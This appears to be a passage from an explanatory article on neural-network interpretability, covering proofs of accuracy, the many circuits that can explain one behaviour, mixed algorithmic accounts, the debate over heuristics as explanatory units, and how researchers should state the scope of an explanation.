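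The length of a proof that a network is accurate gives evidence about the network's method. A short proof must treat many inputs alike, which is possible only if the network does so too, whereas a patchwork of heuristics would need a separate argument for each patch. The existence of a proof is not enough to identify the method, because running every input would prove a lookup table accurate too. Failing to find a short proof is weaker evidence than finding one, since one may exist that nobody has thought of. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents such proofs as a way to score any explanation of a network's mechanism, and also cites later proofs by Wu, Jaburi and others. A program uses the explanation to compute a guaranteed accuracy, and a better explanation gives a higher guarantee with less computation.

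### When several explanations pass

In very small networks, researchers can check every possible explanation instead of stopping at the first good one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is true and that not both are. Another checks whether the first input is true without the second, or the second without the first.

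Researchers searched a network that computes XOR and found 85 circuits that each computed it perfectly on their own. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 interpretations as a set of logical steps. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for ways to match them to the network's neurons. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

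The function a neuron appears to compute can depend on the threshold a researcher chooses. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. A researcher who counts any activation above 0.5 as "true" would conclude that the neuron computes "at least one", while one who uses a threshold of 1.5 would conclude that it computes "both". The activations alone don't favour either threshold.

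As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations (interpreted circuits) rose from 38 to about 910,000. Training a network to compute several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. Keeping only the smallest circuits still left more than one.

There is a general reason to expect the same in networks larger than toy ones. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour, because a network has so many subsets of connections that some must have nearly the same total effect. For example, if four components add 3, 3, 2 and 2 to the right answer's lead, and a lead of 4 is enough, pairing each 3 with a 2 gives two separate circuits that each supply a lead of 5.

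Yavuz found something similar in three language models with two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, he copied 12 neurons' activations from the first step alone. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as Simba, for 28 of 32 combinations of model and question. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer. In those cases, it would be misleading to say that "these 12 neurons" hold the step, because a smaller group is enough and no particular group is required.

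Several different circuits can use the same method. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits using common or rare tokens. The circuits looked different, but they worked on each other's inputs, and in all but the smallest model a shared core kept at least 99% of their performance. The search had apparently chosen different connections that served the same function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varied reasonable choices in the analysis, reports that its circuits were not interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to swap the circuits' inputs or parts and see whether the answers change, because comparing circuit diagrams is not enough.

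Méloux and colleagues ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. Physicists can describe the same motion with two formulations of mechanics that use different quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, if two explanations of a network predict the same answers under every intervention and on every new input, choosing between them may not matter. But a heuristic and an exact method give different answers where the heuristic fails, so a researcher can look for an input or intervention that distinguishes them.

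### Different algorithms for different inputs

A hypothesis that passes 70% of the swap tests could be roughly right everywhere, or exactly right for some inputs and wrong for others. An early paper, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), searched for the largest set of inputs on which one algorithm described the network without any failures. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) allows several algorithms, each for its own set of inputs, and a chosen rate of failure.

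Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The model kept the three numbers separate in the first four layers and had added them all by layer 11. Between those layers, no single account of which numbers it had already added was fully accurate. The researchers therefore assigned each input to the account that fitted it best, or to a "trivial" account that leaves out the intermediate steps. Because the trivial account is always right, assigning every input to it would be accurate but uninformative, so they also measured the share of inputs assigned to a more informative account.

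In a second task, the model evaluated logical expressions such as "not (true and not false)". At layer 10, no single account was perfectly accurate for more than about half of the 64 possible inputs. One combination of accounts, which treated the model as having already applied a "not" for some inputs and as still holding it separately for others, covered 75%. Another combination covered 88%. When Pîslar and colleagues accepted a score of 80%, every account covered all the inputs, so that threshold could not distinguish between them.

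These accounts mostly describe different stages of one calculation, but a researcher could use the same approach for a network that remembers some sums and works out others. However, this approach sorts the inputs by how the tests turned out, so a description with enough groups would fit almost any network. A mixed description can predict what the network does on a new input only if someone can say in advance which group the input belongs to, for example because all the remembered sums have two equal numbers.

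### Whether heuristics should be the basic unit

Interpretability researchers disagree about what to look for inside a network. Some propose that a network is just a large collection of heuristics, in which the outputs of simple rules in one layer feed the rules in the next, and that these heuristics should be the basic unit of explanation.

The best argument for this view is practical. Researchers have repeatedly found narrow rules in trained networks, including the neurons for ranges of sums in Llama and for particular squares in OthelloGPT. Explaining one answer requires only the rules that were active for that answer. The explanation doesn't have to identify a unique set of "true" components, so there can be several good ones. Researchers can explain one answer first, then one task, and eventually the whole network. The view also helps explain why backup parts take over when a researcher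 disables others, since training could easily produce overlapping rules.

Critics reply that the idea is too loose to test, because any computation can be described as a collection of small rules if enough of them are allowed, so no experiment could count against the hypothesis. They add that understanding each rule does not guarantee understanding the whole, just as knowing how a logic gate works does not explain a computer built from billions of them. Supporters accept much of this, and also accept that researchers may find simple rules so often because those are the easiest to find.

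One remedy is to put limits in the definition of a heuristic, for example that each one depends on fewer than five others and passes on no more than 30 bits of information. The hypothesis would then fail if a network needed rules with more inputs or larger outputs. Gross and colleagues suggest another kind of measure, the number of free values that an explanation leaves unspecified. On this measure, a formula would be better than a list of heuristics if it left fewer values unspecified and predicted the network's activations equally well.

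Another objection is that models do more than apply heuristics when they write out their reasoning. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy tested this in 2024 with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". A model that relied on familiar patterns should do best with a shift of 13, by far the most common on the internet, while a model that moved each letter one place at a time should do best with small shifts. If each move is right 99% of the time, such a model would decode a four-letter word correctly 89% of the time with a shift of 3, but only 62% with a shift of 12.

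When decoding shift ciphers, GPT-4 was unusually good at a shift of 13, and otherwise did better with small shifts than with large ones. It also did better when the hidden word was a likely one. The researchers concluded that it combined memorisation with a noisy form of step-by-step reasoning.

Supporters of the heuristics view can explain the same result with rules such as "b becomes a" and "c becomes b", which the model can chain together a limited number of times before it makes a mistake. The two sides are then describing one process at different levels. A complete set of 26 such rules, with a reliable way to repeat them, is an exact algorithm for every shift.

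The written steps do show that the whole system can solve problems that no single rule covers, but they are weaker evidence about what happens in each pass. A model's account of its own method can also be wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of carrying was. In theory, even very simple next-token predictors can run any algorithm if they can write down enough intermediate steps. A researcher therefore has to say whether a claim about heuristics concerns one pass or the whole written calculation.

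### What an explanation should state

A researcher who finds one clean mechanism should next disable it and test which questions the network still answers correctly. If accuracy on some questions hardly changes, the network has another way to answer them, and the researcher can study it while the first mechanism is disabled.

Researchers should also state which inputs their explanation covers and how much it leaves unexplained. "The network finds the largest number by attending to it" is hard to check. A more useful claim is "For any four whole numbers from 0 to 63, this account guarantees that the network is right at least 70% of the time, and its true accuracy is 99.9%," because it gives the range of inputs and the gap between guaranteed and true accuracy. If there is no proof, researchers should report how often the explanation predicts the network's output on inputs they did not use to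 find it, and on which kinds of input it fails.

Some networks may have no short explanation. A table of arbitrary answers for all 12,769 pairs of numbers below 113 takes about 87,000 bits to write down, even with the best compression. A large language model could contain far longer patchworks of rules. Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of deep learning should aim for laws about averages and totals rather than try to describe everything, which would be as useless as a full-scale map. For a patchwork, such a law might let us predict how quickly errors increase with the length of the numbers without listing the rules, but not whether the network will get a particular sum right.

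To predict how a network will behave in a new situation, a researcher needs to know which method it uses there. Suppose a network remembers the answers to two-digit sums and carries digits for longer ones. A researcher who studied only two-digit sums would find the memorised answers and wrongly predict that the network can't add four-digit numbers. Studying only four-digit sums would reveal the carrying method, which the researcher might wrongly expect the network to use for 47 + 38. The researcher can find out which method applies by repeating the intervention on a sample of the new inputs, disabling each known mechanism in turn. Predicting how the network will learn a new task requires a test of learning, such as the inductive bias probe.
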